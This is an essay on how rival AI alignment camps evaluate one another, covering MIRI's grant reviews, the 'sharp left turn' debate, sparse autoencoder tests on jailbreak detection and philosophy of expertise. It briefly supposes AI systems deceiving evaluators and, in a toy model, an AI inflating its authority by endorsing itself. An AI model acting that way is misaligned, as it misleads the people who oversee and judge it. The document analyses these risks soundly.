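| Optimal Predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews from outsiders and advisers together (unpublished) |

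Soares was mostly right about the tone of the reviews. He was wrong about the HOL paper, which he had expected most readers not to understand. Its outside reviewer praised the writing and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One surprise among four forecasts doesn't show that he was a bad forecaster, because his figures imply a roughly even chance that at least one paper would get a good review, if the four outcomes were independent.

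Unlike the other papers, the HOL paper fit clearly within an existing research field. Fallenstein and Kumar had published it at a conference on software for proving theorems, and its reviewer knew that field well enough to say which earlier projects it built on and what it added. By Soares's own account, the asymptotic convergence paper barely fit the study of online learning (prediction from data that arrives one item at a time), but its reviewers judged it by that field's standards. So the best verdict went to the paper whose authors and reviewer had the most training in common. With only one outside reviewer, it's impossible to tell how much of that verdict was due to shared training and how much to the paper's quality.

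MIRI already had a reason to discount unfavourable reviews before they arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its senior researcher, had written that safety techniques which eventually prove useful would probably have very simple cores. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would read the three paragraphs describing such a core and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He also wrote that a difficult proof usually meant MIRI was still confused about the subject, and that most of the benefit came from stating a problem so clearly that other people could see it was unsolved.

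His statement is plausibly true of some good ideas. It also makes a bad review almost useless as evidence, because reviewers would find a profound simple idea and a trivial one equally unimpressive. He wrote it beforehand, so it wasn't an excuse made up afterwards, but he didn't say what reviewers would have had to write for MIRI to conclude that its research was going badly. One critic complained at the time that blaming the verdict on lack of understanding made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than a research group. The critic found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before.

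Soares attributed part of the outcome to a misunderstanding. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that these papers revealed little about MIRI's technical output, but it thought he was warning only about the outside reviews. He had also proposed another paper that was not among the five, "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review.

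### What the reviewers could settle

The two sides resolved some kinds of criticism much better than others, and they had the least trouble with correctness. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the asymptotic convergence result incorrect. One outside reviewer then found places where the proof treated a random quantity as if it were fixed, and wrote that the main result could not be considered established, although it could probably be repaired with considerable effort. The other outside reviewer also wanted tighter proofs. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the paper, published clarifications. The reviewers and MIRI agreed on what makes a proof valid, so MIRI could answer specific objections directly.

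They agreed less about difficulty, and the outside reviewers also disagreed with each other. One thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results of the asymptotic convergence paper in a day or two. The other estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right knowledge would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The first knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the second listed nine earlier works on delayed feedback and said a theorem in one of them already covered some unbounded delays. The paper was only 16 pages long, and both reviewers worked in much the same specialty. Some of the variation an outsider sees in reviews of a camp's work is therefore ordinary disagreement among reviewers, which would exist without any camps.

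The real difference between the two sides' standards was over significance. The algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" is extremely slow, with a running time that grows doubly exponentially. One outside reviewer complained that the paper didn't discuss this, even though it was meant to help reasoners with limited computing power. Soares replied that earlier theories of ideal reasoning couldn't run on any computer at all, so an algorithm that eventually finishes was progress. Both knew how slow the algorithm was, but the reviewer wanted something real decision-makers could use, while Soares wanted a definition of good reasoning that didn't require infinite resources, and planned to work towards tighter limits from there.

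One of the advisers objected that the paper's guarantees concern what a system will believe after unlimited thinking. A real system has to act after a limited time, and the paper's system could be certain of something false as long as it would later correct itself. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning. Q-learning is a way for an AI system to learn how valuable its possible actions are, but it systematically overestimates their value. Double Q-learning fixes that, and it improved the performance of existing systems in experiments. Soares agreed that this was worth working on, but he expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help and thought MIRI could add more by taking up questions they would neglect. On this point, he and the adviser disagreed more about who should do which research than about what good research looks like.

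Much of this depended on predictions about how people would build advanced AI. The advisers had a strong consensus that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. One expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when useful, and therefore thought problems about systems that prove theorems about themselves would probably never arise. Another expected that developers would have to train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were.

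Soares accepted that, by default, people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of how early smarter-than-human systems reason. He said he disagreed with the advisers about two other forecasts. He thought aligning such systems without this understanding would be much harder than they expected, and that basic research had a better chance than they expected of changing which kind of AI arrived first. The first forecast is still unresolved. The second looks wrong so far, because ten years later the leading AI systems all come from deep learning and theoretical research hasn't steered the industry towards anything else.

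A better forecast wouldn't have resolved the disagreements over taste and intuition. The adviser who preferred double Q-learning also wrote that "Inductive Coherence" didn't feel like the kind of deep result that illuminates other things, and called this a matter of aesthetic. Soares said that choosing which gaps in a theory to investigate depends on mathematical intuition, and that he had found it really difficult to convey the reasoning behind such intuitions. He hoped people could judge them more objectively once MIRI had a record of solving problems or failing to. That is a reasonable hope for a branch of mathematics, but it couldn't help a funder who had to decide that year.

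### The favourable review of 2017

MIRI thought its best result was logical induction, which it had not yet written up and which grew out of two of the papers that had impressed nobody. Soares considered those two papers, on inductive coherence and asymptotic convergence, interesting mainly as a pair. Simple methods for respecting logic and simple methods for learning from patterns interfered with each other, and logical induction combined the two.

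Logical induction works like a market in mathematical claims. A claim pays one dollar if it turns out to be true, and its current price serves as its probability. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market kept pricing two incompatible claims at 60 cents each. A trader could sell one of each for $1.20, never owe more than $1, and repeat the trade forever. She could also profit if the market kept overpricing the claim that the next digit of π is a 7. Prices that no such trader can exploit must therefore come to fit both the rules of logic and patterns like the frequency of π's digits. They proved that an algorithm can generate such prices, although it is far too slow for practical use.

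In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was about half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year, and it had to raise the other half elsewhere. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had decided against giving MIRI a grant of nearly the same annual size.

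Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for its large grant to MIRI. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and was rated outstanding by at least one close adviser and by the machine learning community generally. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who met all three conditions to a similar degree and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical research. The second reason was that it had since made other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

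The reviewer's reputation in another field was therefore part of the stated case for the funding. This was sensible, because MIRI's researchers had long said their own work was good, and Open Philanthropy couldn't tell how much to trust their judgment. A reviewer whose reputation came from machine learning had less reason to flatter agent foundations, and had earned that reputation by meeting standards Open Philanthropy already trusted.

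But one review can change a decision without settling the question behind it. Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, though it now saw a more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. The enthusiastic review came from one person, after many other readers had been unenthusiastic, and the announcement neither named the reviewer nor set out their arguments. The record would look much the same whether logical induction was better than the papers of 2016, in which case the outside experts were right both times, or the new reviewer just had unusual taste.

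In 2017 Dewey estimated a roughly 10% chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, partly because it had so few strong advocates among AI researchers. He thought MIRI's unfamiliar style explained some of the lack of enthusiasm, but not all. Reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and some AI researchers were enthusiastic about other topics MIRI had raised, such as how to specify human values. If researchers had simply been prejudiced against MIRI, they would probably have ignored those topics too.

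Dewey also gave a counterexample. Based on conversations with a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated MIRI's work on decision theory, he was fairly sure it was a significant advance. Yet far fewer professional philosophers advocated for it than he would have expected for work that good, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. So he believed a profession can overlook good work from outsiders. He didn't think the same had happened with AI researchers, because he knew of no comparable group of careful readers who had been convinced.

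This evidence covers one organisation and a handful of papers, most of them read by at most two outsiders. The funder picked the reviewers, and it already suspected that safety research works best when closely tied to machine learning. The outside academics weren't members of a rival alignment camp, so only the four advisers' opinions come close to one camp's verdict on another. The case shows that a careful verdict can still leave the people who commissioned it unsure, but it is too little evidence to tell how often camps misjudge one another.

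### Agent foundations judges the other camps

Soares in turn argued in a 2022 post that various plans for alignment miss the hard parts of the problem. He put the most stress on what he called the "sharp left turn". He expected that at some point an AI system's abilities would start working in many areas beyond its training, and that its alignment wouldn't carry over equally well. The standard analogy is with evolution, which gave people a sex drive that led them to have children. This worked until people became clever enough to invent birth control. Soares went through many current research proposals and explained why he thought this problem was neglected.

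One of them came from Christiano, who by then was working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC wanted to train a "reporter", a component that would truthfully answer questions about what a model knows. Soares thought the model might gain new abilities in a way the training process didn't control, and that the reporter could then quickly become unable to interpret the model's concepts.

Christiano replied that this was too vague to be useful. ARC's method was to describe a particular way an AI might think, look for a case in which ARC's proposal would fail, and then try to fix the proposal. He asked Soares for such a case and said he couldn't find one that looked fatal. He suspected that Soares's sense of the hard part hadn't been tested much against either reality or formal reasoning. Christiano added that he probably understood MIRI's position better than almost anyone outside the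 organization, but still couldn't tell whether Soares had an argument he was missing.

John Wentworth, whose selection theorems belong to agent foundations, answered that Christiano was assuming the hard part could already be stated concretely. He argued that if the hard part is finding the right way to state the problem, a researcher who takes up only problems with concrete examples will never get to it. Christiano said that by "concrete" he meant that somebody should be able to give examples and say where in a plan the trouble would appear, not that the problem had to be formal. He was happy to look for a deeper pattern behind many failures, but he thought nobody had collected such failures for the sharp left turn to explain.

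This looks like a dispute between schools in Kuhn's sense, since the two sides disagreed about what counts as identifying a problem. Other replies were about facts. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that the plans he favoured didn't deal much with a sharp left turn, but he thought one was unlikely and was working on the cases he did expect. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20% and had written a similar list of doubts about current research, but he objected to how confident Soares was. Shah and Ngo could change their minds if they saw an AI system's abilities suddenly outrun its alignment.

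Several researchers also said Soares had got their work wrong. One of Christiano's colleagues wrote that ARC's project was meant for a different part of the alignment problem. Wentworth said he didn't spend most of his time on the topic Soares had attributed to him. Soares had written part of the post as imaginary conversations with other researchers, and one reader said he should have quoted their published work. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had at least read the papers they were judging, and MIRI could respond to specific passages.

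Another reader welcomed the attempt because so few people in the field engage seriously with one another's research. This reader feared that alignment was establishing a class of experts committed in advance to believing that their own work was good and their problems could be solved. The same charge applies to agent foundations researchers, who have an equal interest in concluding that everyone else is working on the wrong thing.

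### Interpretability judged by its usefulness

The harshest recent criticism of interpretability came from its own researchers, who adopted the empirical camp's demand for strong baselines when they tested sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal values as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, will correspond to something a person can understand, such as a request for something dangerous.

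In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team tested whether this helps with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users typed. They compared it with a linear probe, which gives an alarm if a weighted sum of the model's internal values is high enough. The test included jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules) that hadn't appeared in the training data. The team expected a detector built from a few understandable latents to do better on these, because a probe that uses every internal value can learn accidental features of the old jailbreaks, and a detector with only a few meaningful inputs should be less prone to this.

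The sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probes, which took little compute and were almost perfect. The team announced that, because of this result and parallel work, it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Neel Nanda, whose 2022 guide had helped define the mechanistic community, co-wrote the paper. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed good at finding poor-quality data and at spotting accidental correlations that a probe had picked up, but simpler methods then achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers said they had repeatedly mistaken promising results for real improvements, which vanished when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. This discouraged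 them because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to perform better.

This is good evidence because the people who produced it had hoped for a different result. In the argument over MIRI, each side mostly kept its opinion of the research. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, accepted a test in which a weighted sum could beat their favourite tool, and some changed their plans when it did. They could do so because detecting harmful requests is a task that exists now and has right answers.

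Some critics thought the test was unfair because it used sparse autoencoders only to limit how many inputs the detector could have. They argued that a tool for understanding should be given to someone who can use the understanding, for example by looking through the latents and discarding obviously irrelevant ones. If that person still couldn't beat a probe, the result would be stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves said they couldn't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

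Nanda and colleagues then argued that the whole field should turn to pragmatic interpretability, which tests techniques on safety tasks. If a cruder method beats a technique on those tasks, a researcher who accepts this argument can no longer defend the technique by saying that it reveals how the model works.

One critic of the programme argues that it gets the worst of both approaches. Its researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, then have to compete with people who skip that work. They are supposed to pursue both understanding and measured results, but only the results are easy to see, so only projects that improve them will survive. The critic's example is a method in which one language model describes another's internal values in words. Its developers warn that the description can include things that aren't in the values, and that nobody can trace parts of the description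 back to particular values. Such a tool might do well on a safety task without revealing what the model was thinking.

The critic is right that a method can be useful without providing understanding. A company can use a probe that catches every known kind of harmful request, but it may not know whether the probe will catch a kind that nobody has thought of. Understanding was supposed to help with that problem. But when the DeepMind team tested new jailbreaks, the supposedly more understandable method did worse on them. People who defend understanding for its own sake need another way to show that they have achieved it.

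Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) supplied one such test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and it didn't depend on usefulness. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check whether a sparse autoencoder found them. In the ICML conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, yet accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data. A researcher who checked only how well the designs rebuilt the data would have thought they were working.

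Artificial data may differ from what happens inside a language model, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how many real features the tools miss. But most of the designs did badly at finding the features in the artificial data, and finding features is what interpretability researchers had wanted them for. That makes it harder to say that sparse autoencoders did worse than probes only because usefulness was the wrong standard.

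## Does a school's endorsement show that its members are experts?

Korznikov and colleagues could check whether sparse autoencoders found the right features because they had put the features into the data themselves. The head of the AI company has no known answers to check against, and she has to decide how much to trust the empirical camp's praise for her AI model's paper. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen asks how people in her position can find experts in a subject they don't know, and what happens in subjects where they can't.

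### What an outsider can check

Nguyen, a philosopher, calls a subject obvious if it has tests whose results an average adult can read. You can test an axe-thrower by pointing at a target, and you can tell that a mechanic has fixed your car without knowing what was wrong with it. Some subjects are obvious only as a whole. Nguyen can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer writes, but planes rarely crash, so he trusts the discipline and therefore has a reason to trust its licences and peer review. In a subject like this, a group's endorsement of its own members is good evidence that they are experts.

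A subject is subtle if outsiders have no such test. To Nguyen, a good proof in number theory looks the same as machine-made garbage. He can't tell a real number theorist from a fraud, and if two real ones disagree, he can't tell which is better.

An outsider may still be able to identify the experts in a subtle field if a tested field depends on it. Few people can judge particle physics, but anyone can see that a nuclear reactor works, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physicists. Nguyen trusts the physicists because the engineers do. He calls this indirect calibration, a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher.

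According to Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), Kitcher used the term more narrowly, to describe how scientists judge one another. A scientist calibrates a colleague directly by comparing the colleague's opinions with her own, or indirectly by asking other scientists whom she has already calibrated directly. Either way, the scientist starts from her own opinions about the subject, but the head of the company has none that she trusts. Nguyen's version is more useful to her because it starts from something she can see, like a working reactor.

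A subject is isolated if no tested field depends on it. A cognitive island is a subject that is both subtle and isolated, so only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and art. Nobody outside music depends on a free jazz critic's verdicts, and people who don't enjoy free jazz can easily suspect that it is a fraud.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks every academic discipline is at least subtle. A university dean can't judge job candidates outside her own field, so she relies on the department, and even the department often counts a candidate's peer-reviewed papers instead of judging them. Nguyen also allows for near-islands, which he calls cognitive swamps, with tests or links to other fields that outsiders find hard to use. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

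### Why islands still have useful experts

Some philosophers think expert advice is useless on an island, meaning a subject where only experts can recognise other experts. Michael Cholbi argued that only moral experts can recognise other moral experts, and they don't need advice, so the people who need moral advice can never find it. This is called the credentials problem, and Nguyen points out that if the argument works for morality, it works for every island.

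He thinks it fails because it divides people into complete novices and experts who need no help. Most people who want advice are somewhere in between, and only the complete novice is helpless. Nguyen, for example, has musical training and often asks other musicians for advice. You might defer to a friend who reaches the same moral conclusions as you but much faster. You might also trust someone about a blind spot you know you have, because her judgement is good wherever you can check it.

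The agreement problem arises when I judge people's expertise by whether they agree with me. I can then recognise people who know as much as I do, but not people who know more, because every disagreement counts against the other person. Nguyen answers that I can also look at how we came to agree. If my adviser keeps producing arguments that I hadn't thought of but accept after considering them, I have reason to think she knows more than I do.

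A researcher could judge an AI in the same way. In the essay on training AI to do alignment research, the author proposed something similar, expecting to agree with the AI when it criticized the author's mistakes. This can be a reasonable test for someone who knows enough to see a mistake once the AI has pointed it out. It doesn't help the head of the company, who would have to trust the researcher's judgment.

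Nguyen thinks the public licence problem has no solution on an island. A public licence is a way of evaluating experts that all parties to a dispute accept. Sarah McGrath argued that morality has nothing like an eye exam to show whose moral vision is good. Without such a test, people choose experts by their own judgement, so those who disagree about the subject also disagree about the experts. Even when they agree on who the experts are, they may rank them differently, as libertarians and progressives do with economists.

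People with similar judgement can still certify one another as experts. An alignment camp does this when it hires, funds or publishes people by its own standards. A member of the empirical camp may be right to trust a colleague on this basis, but may have no way to justify that trust to a theorist who rejects the standards.

### How bad judgement finds bad advisers

People often ask for advice to catch their own errors, but this may fail when they can't independently check whether their advisers are experts. Without such a check, someone who chooses experts by her own judgement and then relies on them to correct it risks what Nguyen calls a "runaway echo chamber".

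Suppose a grant-maker slightly overrates clean results on small models. She picks advisers whose work impresses her, and they like such results even more than she does. Their approval makes her more confident in her taste, so she applies it more strictly when choosing the next adviser. A grant-maker who overrates elegant theorems could go wrong in the same way. Both could make this mistake despite being diligent and honest and asking for a second opinion.

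Nguyen's examples are more extreme, such as a racist who picks more fanatical racists as advisers. He thinks people whose judgement is more right than wrong can use experts to improve it, so a small error doesn't have to grow. If the grant-maker picks advisers for their general good sense, they may notice her bias, as the friend notices the blind spot. Her bias is more likely to grow if it also affects which advisers she thinks are good.

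She could stop choosing and listen to everyone equally. Bert Baumgaertner tested this in computer models, and it helped only when people's confidence was a good sign that they were right. Otherwise it spread the most entrenched beliefs. Nguyen found this disheartening and has no better remedy.

### Are the alignment camps islands?

None of the three camps is completely isolated. The empirical camp is the easiest for outsiders to check. The head of the company can read a chatbot's answers and see that some are malicious, so she can understand the main result of the emergent misalignment study. The camp is also linked to a tested industry. AI companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop this method, and widely used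 products now depend on it.

Interpretability has weaker links. An outsider can see that a model stops continuing a pattern when researchers switch off certain attention heads, but she needs a specialist to explain why this matters. Interpretability relies on neuroscience, but that doesn't help her, because she needs a tested field that relies on interpretability. A company that uses linear probes to catch harmful requests is a link of the right kind, but only for the probes.

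Mathematicians outside the agent foundations camp can check its proofs. In Open Philanthropy's review, the MIRI paper that did best was also the one that belonged most clearly to an outside field. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether the camp's definitions capture real agents, and it would be difficult to name a product that would fail if they didn't.

But a link is evidence only for what the tested field uses. A working reactor is evidence for the physics its designers relied on, but not for string theory, even if the same professor teaches both. Similarly, a well-behaved chatbot shows that empirical researchers can influence how today's models treat their users. It shows much less about whether they can keep a system honest when it is more capable than they are. On that question, all three camps are in something like Nguyen's swamp.

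Time might help a novice judge who is an expert, since forecasts can be checked later. Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. In his example, only specialists could say in 2000 whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things must know something about the subject. The camps make forecasts too, such as that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment. However, some of these may come true only when it is too late to use the information, and others may be hard to check even then, because a system that deceives people successfully looks like an honest one.

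The head of the company could also ask the camps to debate in front of her. Goldman accepts such a debate as weak evidence of expertise. If one expert answers every objection and the other often can't, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't judge the answers. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. They are an even poorer sign in a language model, which can reply fluently whether or not it is correct.

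### How much does a second endorsement add?

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. He assumes that authorities certify people who have mastered what the authorities consider the fundamental methods and who accept what they consider the basic facts. If so, a school's endorsement mainly shows that someone meets the school's standards, and a second endorsement from the same school may add no new evidence.

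He made the point with Bayes's rule, which tells you how far to change your mind when you get new evidence. Let H be the claim that the AI's training method works, and let X and Y be two experts. When the head of the company learns that X believes H, she should multiply her odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

When she learns that Y believes it too, she should multiply again by

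P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. A follower believes whatever the guru believes, so both probabilities in Y's fraction are 1 and the odds don't change. The odds also don't change if a less devoted follower agrees with the guru 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

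Suppose, for illustration, that X approves 80% of the methods that work and 20% of those that don't, and that the head of the company initially gives a method a 50% chance of working. X's approval raises that to 80%. Approval from a colleague who just repeats X's verdict leaves it at 80%. Approval from a colleague who is as reliable as X and has run a separate experiment raises it to 94%. If the colleague instead shares X's training but catches some of X's mistakes, agreeing with X 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, the colleague's approval raises it from 80% to 86%.

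Members of one school can catch each other's mistakes by looking for objections to each other's reasoning. In Goldman's example, Y listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections that X never considered, and finds that the objections fail. But people who trained together are less likely to question an assumption they all share.

Goldman also worried about biases that affect a whole research group, such as a habit of exaggerating evidence to win funding. He cited a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The head of the company should remember this if the researchers praising her model are also her employees.

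In *When Experts Disagree*, David Coady (2006) replied that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general. He agreed that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he thought Goldman's formal argument relied on an illegitimate assumption and found his examples unconvincing.

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that dependent opinions tend to add some evidence. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with a cheat in a logic exam who looks at the answers of three good students. Anna has one answer and Beth has another, which Chad copied. On Lackey's view, Chad's answer can add evidence, depending on how he came to copy it. If he checked Beth's answer first, it has passed a check that Anna's hasn't. If he only made sure that Beth was good at logic, the cheat still has a little more evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, Lackey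 accepts that his answer adds nothing, but only because someone who copies blindly is less rational than Beth.

Much of this fits Goldman's formula, because if Chad checks Beth's claims before copying them, he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. Lackey's argument is therefore a good reason to ask how a follower came to agree, but it doesn't show that every follower's opinion counts.

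Barnett's own example is closer to the problem of rival schools. Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from how the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone has equally good evidence for their own. Dawn judges that a particular chicken is female, and the millions judge that it is male. If nobody misapplies their method, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, even though the millions are all as rational as Dawn and nobody is copying anyone. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty from one you had already counted.

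By this rule, a tenth experimentalist's praise for the AI's paper is worth little if it could be predicted from the other nine's views, and the theorists' dismissal is worth equally little if they would have dismissed any paper without a theory. The head of the company learns more from an experimentalist who finds fault with the method or a theorist who admires it. *Value of Independence Between Experts* (2024) adds that groups with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a false hypothesis.

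### Groups that decide their own membership

Stephen Turner sorts experts by who recognises them, and the P2P Foundation's *Experts* lists his five types. Everyone recognises doctors and physicists. Particular customers recognise the author of a self-help book. Only the members of a sect recognise its theologians. Think-tank researchers address the public, with support from influential people who want the public to accept the researchers' opinions. The fifth type advises bureaucracies that have the power to carry out its advice.

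A camp whose experts nobody else recognises is in the same position as the theologians. But alignment researchers also have something in common with Turner's think-tank researchers. Charities that worry about AI disasters pay for much of their work, and companies that want to sell AI employ many of them. This support shows that somebody outside the camp finds it useful, but it isn't an independent test of the camp's claims.

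Turner (2001), in *What is the Problem with Experts?*, discusses the view that the public has the final say over experts' authority because it can accept or reject their claims. He notes that many claims to expertise fail to win acceptance. On this view, a camp can give its members authority only inside the camp, and the head of the company is one of the people who decide whether they have any outside it.

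Members of a group may disagree about who belongs to it. Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, treat this as a problem of combining opinions. "J" can stand for any group, such as Sikhs or Jews. Each person in a society lists everyone they consider a J, and a rule combines these lists into one.

The simplest rule for deciding who belongs to a group, J, is that you are a J if you call yourself one. Kasher and Rubinstein showed that only this rule meets five conditions, and Sung and Dimitrov later proved that three of the five are enough, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"* (2005). The rule may suit political groups, but it is a bad way to identify surgeons, and Kasher and Rubinstein accept that fairness doesn't require it for professions.

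Majority voting can contradict what everybody believes. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom agree that some of them are experts and some aren't. Ruth lists herself and Sam, Sam lists Ruth and Tom, and Tom lists Sam and himself. Each name appears on two of the three lists, so the majority accepts all of them. Kasher and Rubinstein use an earlier theorem to show that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They require that a rule never accept everyone or no one, that it follow any unanimous opinion about a person, and that it decide each person's case only by the opinions about that person. Only dictatorships, in which one individual's list always wins, meet all three requirements.

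Kasher had earlier proposed starting with the people whom everyone accepts, adding anyone whom at least one of them accepts, and repeating this until the list stops growing. If two schools reject each other completely, the list stays empty. If everyone accepts one person who accepts members of both schools, the list may grow to include both schools and any AI that a single listed member endorses. Kasher and Rubinstein also mention a stricter version, in which newcomers must claim membership and everyone already on the list must accept them, so a single sceptic on the list could keep the AI out.

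Kasher and Rubinstein call their analysis a purely logical exercise, and it can't show which rule is right. In *On how to identify experts in a community*, Balázs Sziklai argues that expert groups need completely different rules from ethnic groups. In *Ranking institutions within a discipline* (2021), Sziklai uses citations to identify a field's expert institutions, and his key condition is that the chosen institutions support each other's membership. Two schools that each cite only their own members would both meet that condition.

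### An illustration with two schools and an AI

These rules only include or exclude people. The model below instead gives people more or less authority. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Schools A and B have three members each. In every round, each person passes all their authority to the people they endorse, so an endorsement from someone with a lot of authority counts for more. Everyone treats each school's members equally, so we only need to track the schools' total authority. We call these totals A and B, and they add up to 100%.

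If nobody endorses anyone in the other school, each school receives exactly as much endorsement as it gives. The starting split between the schools therefore never changes, whether it is 90 to 10 or 10 to 90.

Now suppose A's members give 2% of their endorsement to B, and B's members give 8% of theirs to A. The totals stop changing when

A = 0.98A + 0.08B

B = 0.02A + 0.92B.

Both equations reduce to 0.02A = 0.08B, meaning that A loses as much authority as it gains in each round. So A has four times B's authority, or 80% against 20%. The starting split doesn't affect this result, because the distance from it shrinks by a tenth in every round. School A ends up with more authority because its members credit outsiders less. If they stopped endorsing B altogether and B's members carried on as before, A would end up with all the authority. The result would be the same whether A's members withheld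 endorsements because their standards were high or because they never read B's papers.

Next, add an AI. School B gives it 30% of its endorsement, still gives 8% to A, and keeps 62%. The AI endorses only B. The equations become

A = 0.98A + 0.08B

B = 0.02A + 0.62B + AI

AI = 0.30B.

A still has four times B's authority, and the AI has 0.3 times B's. Dividing 100% in the ratio 4 to 1 to 0.3 gives these shares.

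| | Total authority | Authority per member |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 75.5% | 25.2% |
| School B | 18.9% | 6.3% |
| The AI | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The AI ranks near a member of B and far below a member of A. B couldn't close the gap by endorsing the AI more strongly. Even if B gave the AI all of the 92% it doesn't give to A, the AI would have 15.5% and each member of A would have 22.5%.

The AI could gain much more authority by endorsing itself. If it gave itself 90% of its endorsement and gave B the other 10%, it would have 37.5% of all authority, compared with 16.7% for each member of A, even though nobody would have learned anything new about its research. Anyone using such a measure should therefore ignore an AI's endorsements of itself, and probably those from other copies of the same model. But A's members also owe their position to the 98% of their endorsement that they give one another,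 so it would be hard to explain why only the AI's self-endorsement is suspect.

Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin proposed a similar measure for scientific journals in 1976. In their method, a citation counts for more if it comes from an influential journal, and a journal's influence depends on the citations it receives. If someone ranked the alignment camps this way and included citations within each camp, a camp could raise its rank by citing the others less. Lada Adamic and colleagues tested a related algorithm, PageRank, as a way to find experts on a help forum for the programming language Java. Forum users can run the code an expert recommends and see whether it works, which is a check that the model lacks.

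The model leaves out much else. It gives every endorsement full weight, even those from Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors. It treats a theorist's harsh criticism the same as silence. It keeps the percentages fixed, although real researchers might cite the other school less if it ignored them, or more if its methods worked. It also assumes that nobody belongs to both schools and that no money or jobs come from outside.

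Most importantly, there is no test. In the example of the two schools without the AI, suppose a funder takes a tenth of everyone's authority in every round and redistributes it according to test results. If the schools do equally well, A's share falls from 80% to 64%. If B gets the whole tenth every time, B ends up with 62%, even though neither school has changed whom it endorses. But both schools would have to accept the funder's test, and on an island they have no public licence that would let them agree on one.

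## How much do reviewers favour their own school?

Real reviewers may favour their own school more or less than the invented members of schools A and B did. Studies of peer review in other sciences give some idea of how much, though the statistical ones didn't record which school anyone belonged to. They recorded related facts, such as who had written papers together, and their results seem contradictory at first.

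### Favouring friends and favouring a way of thinking

The sociologists Travis and Collins (1991) watched committees award grants for Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. They were more worried about reviewers favouring people who think about the subject as they do, which they called cognitive particularism, than about the usual complaint that members looked after their friends and their own universities. They thought that favouring friends and universities had little effect on the overall direction of science. When a physicist helps an old friend, the money may still pay for much the same physics, but a rival line of research may get nothing if he favours his own school.

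Some committee members were aware of this. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) repeats some remarks that Travis and Collins heard in discussions of physics grants. One member complained that a set of referees was a club that didn't move with the times. Another asked for more reports on a proposal because all the referees came from the same camp and "belonged to a mutual admiration society".

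Remarks like these show that committees sometimes tried to correct for camps, but not how much the camps had affected the reports. The people making the remarks may also have belonged to camps, and someone in a rival school could see any group of enthusiastic referees as a mutual admiration society.

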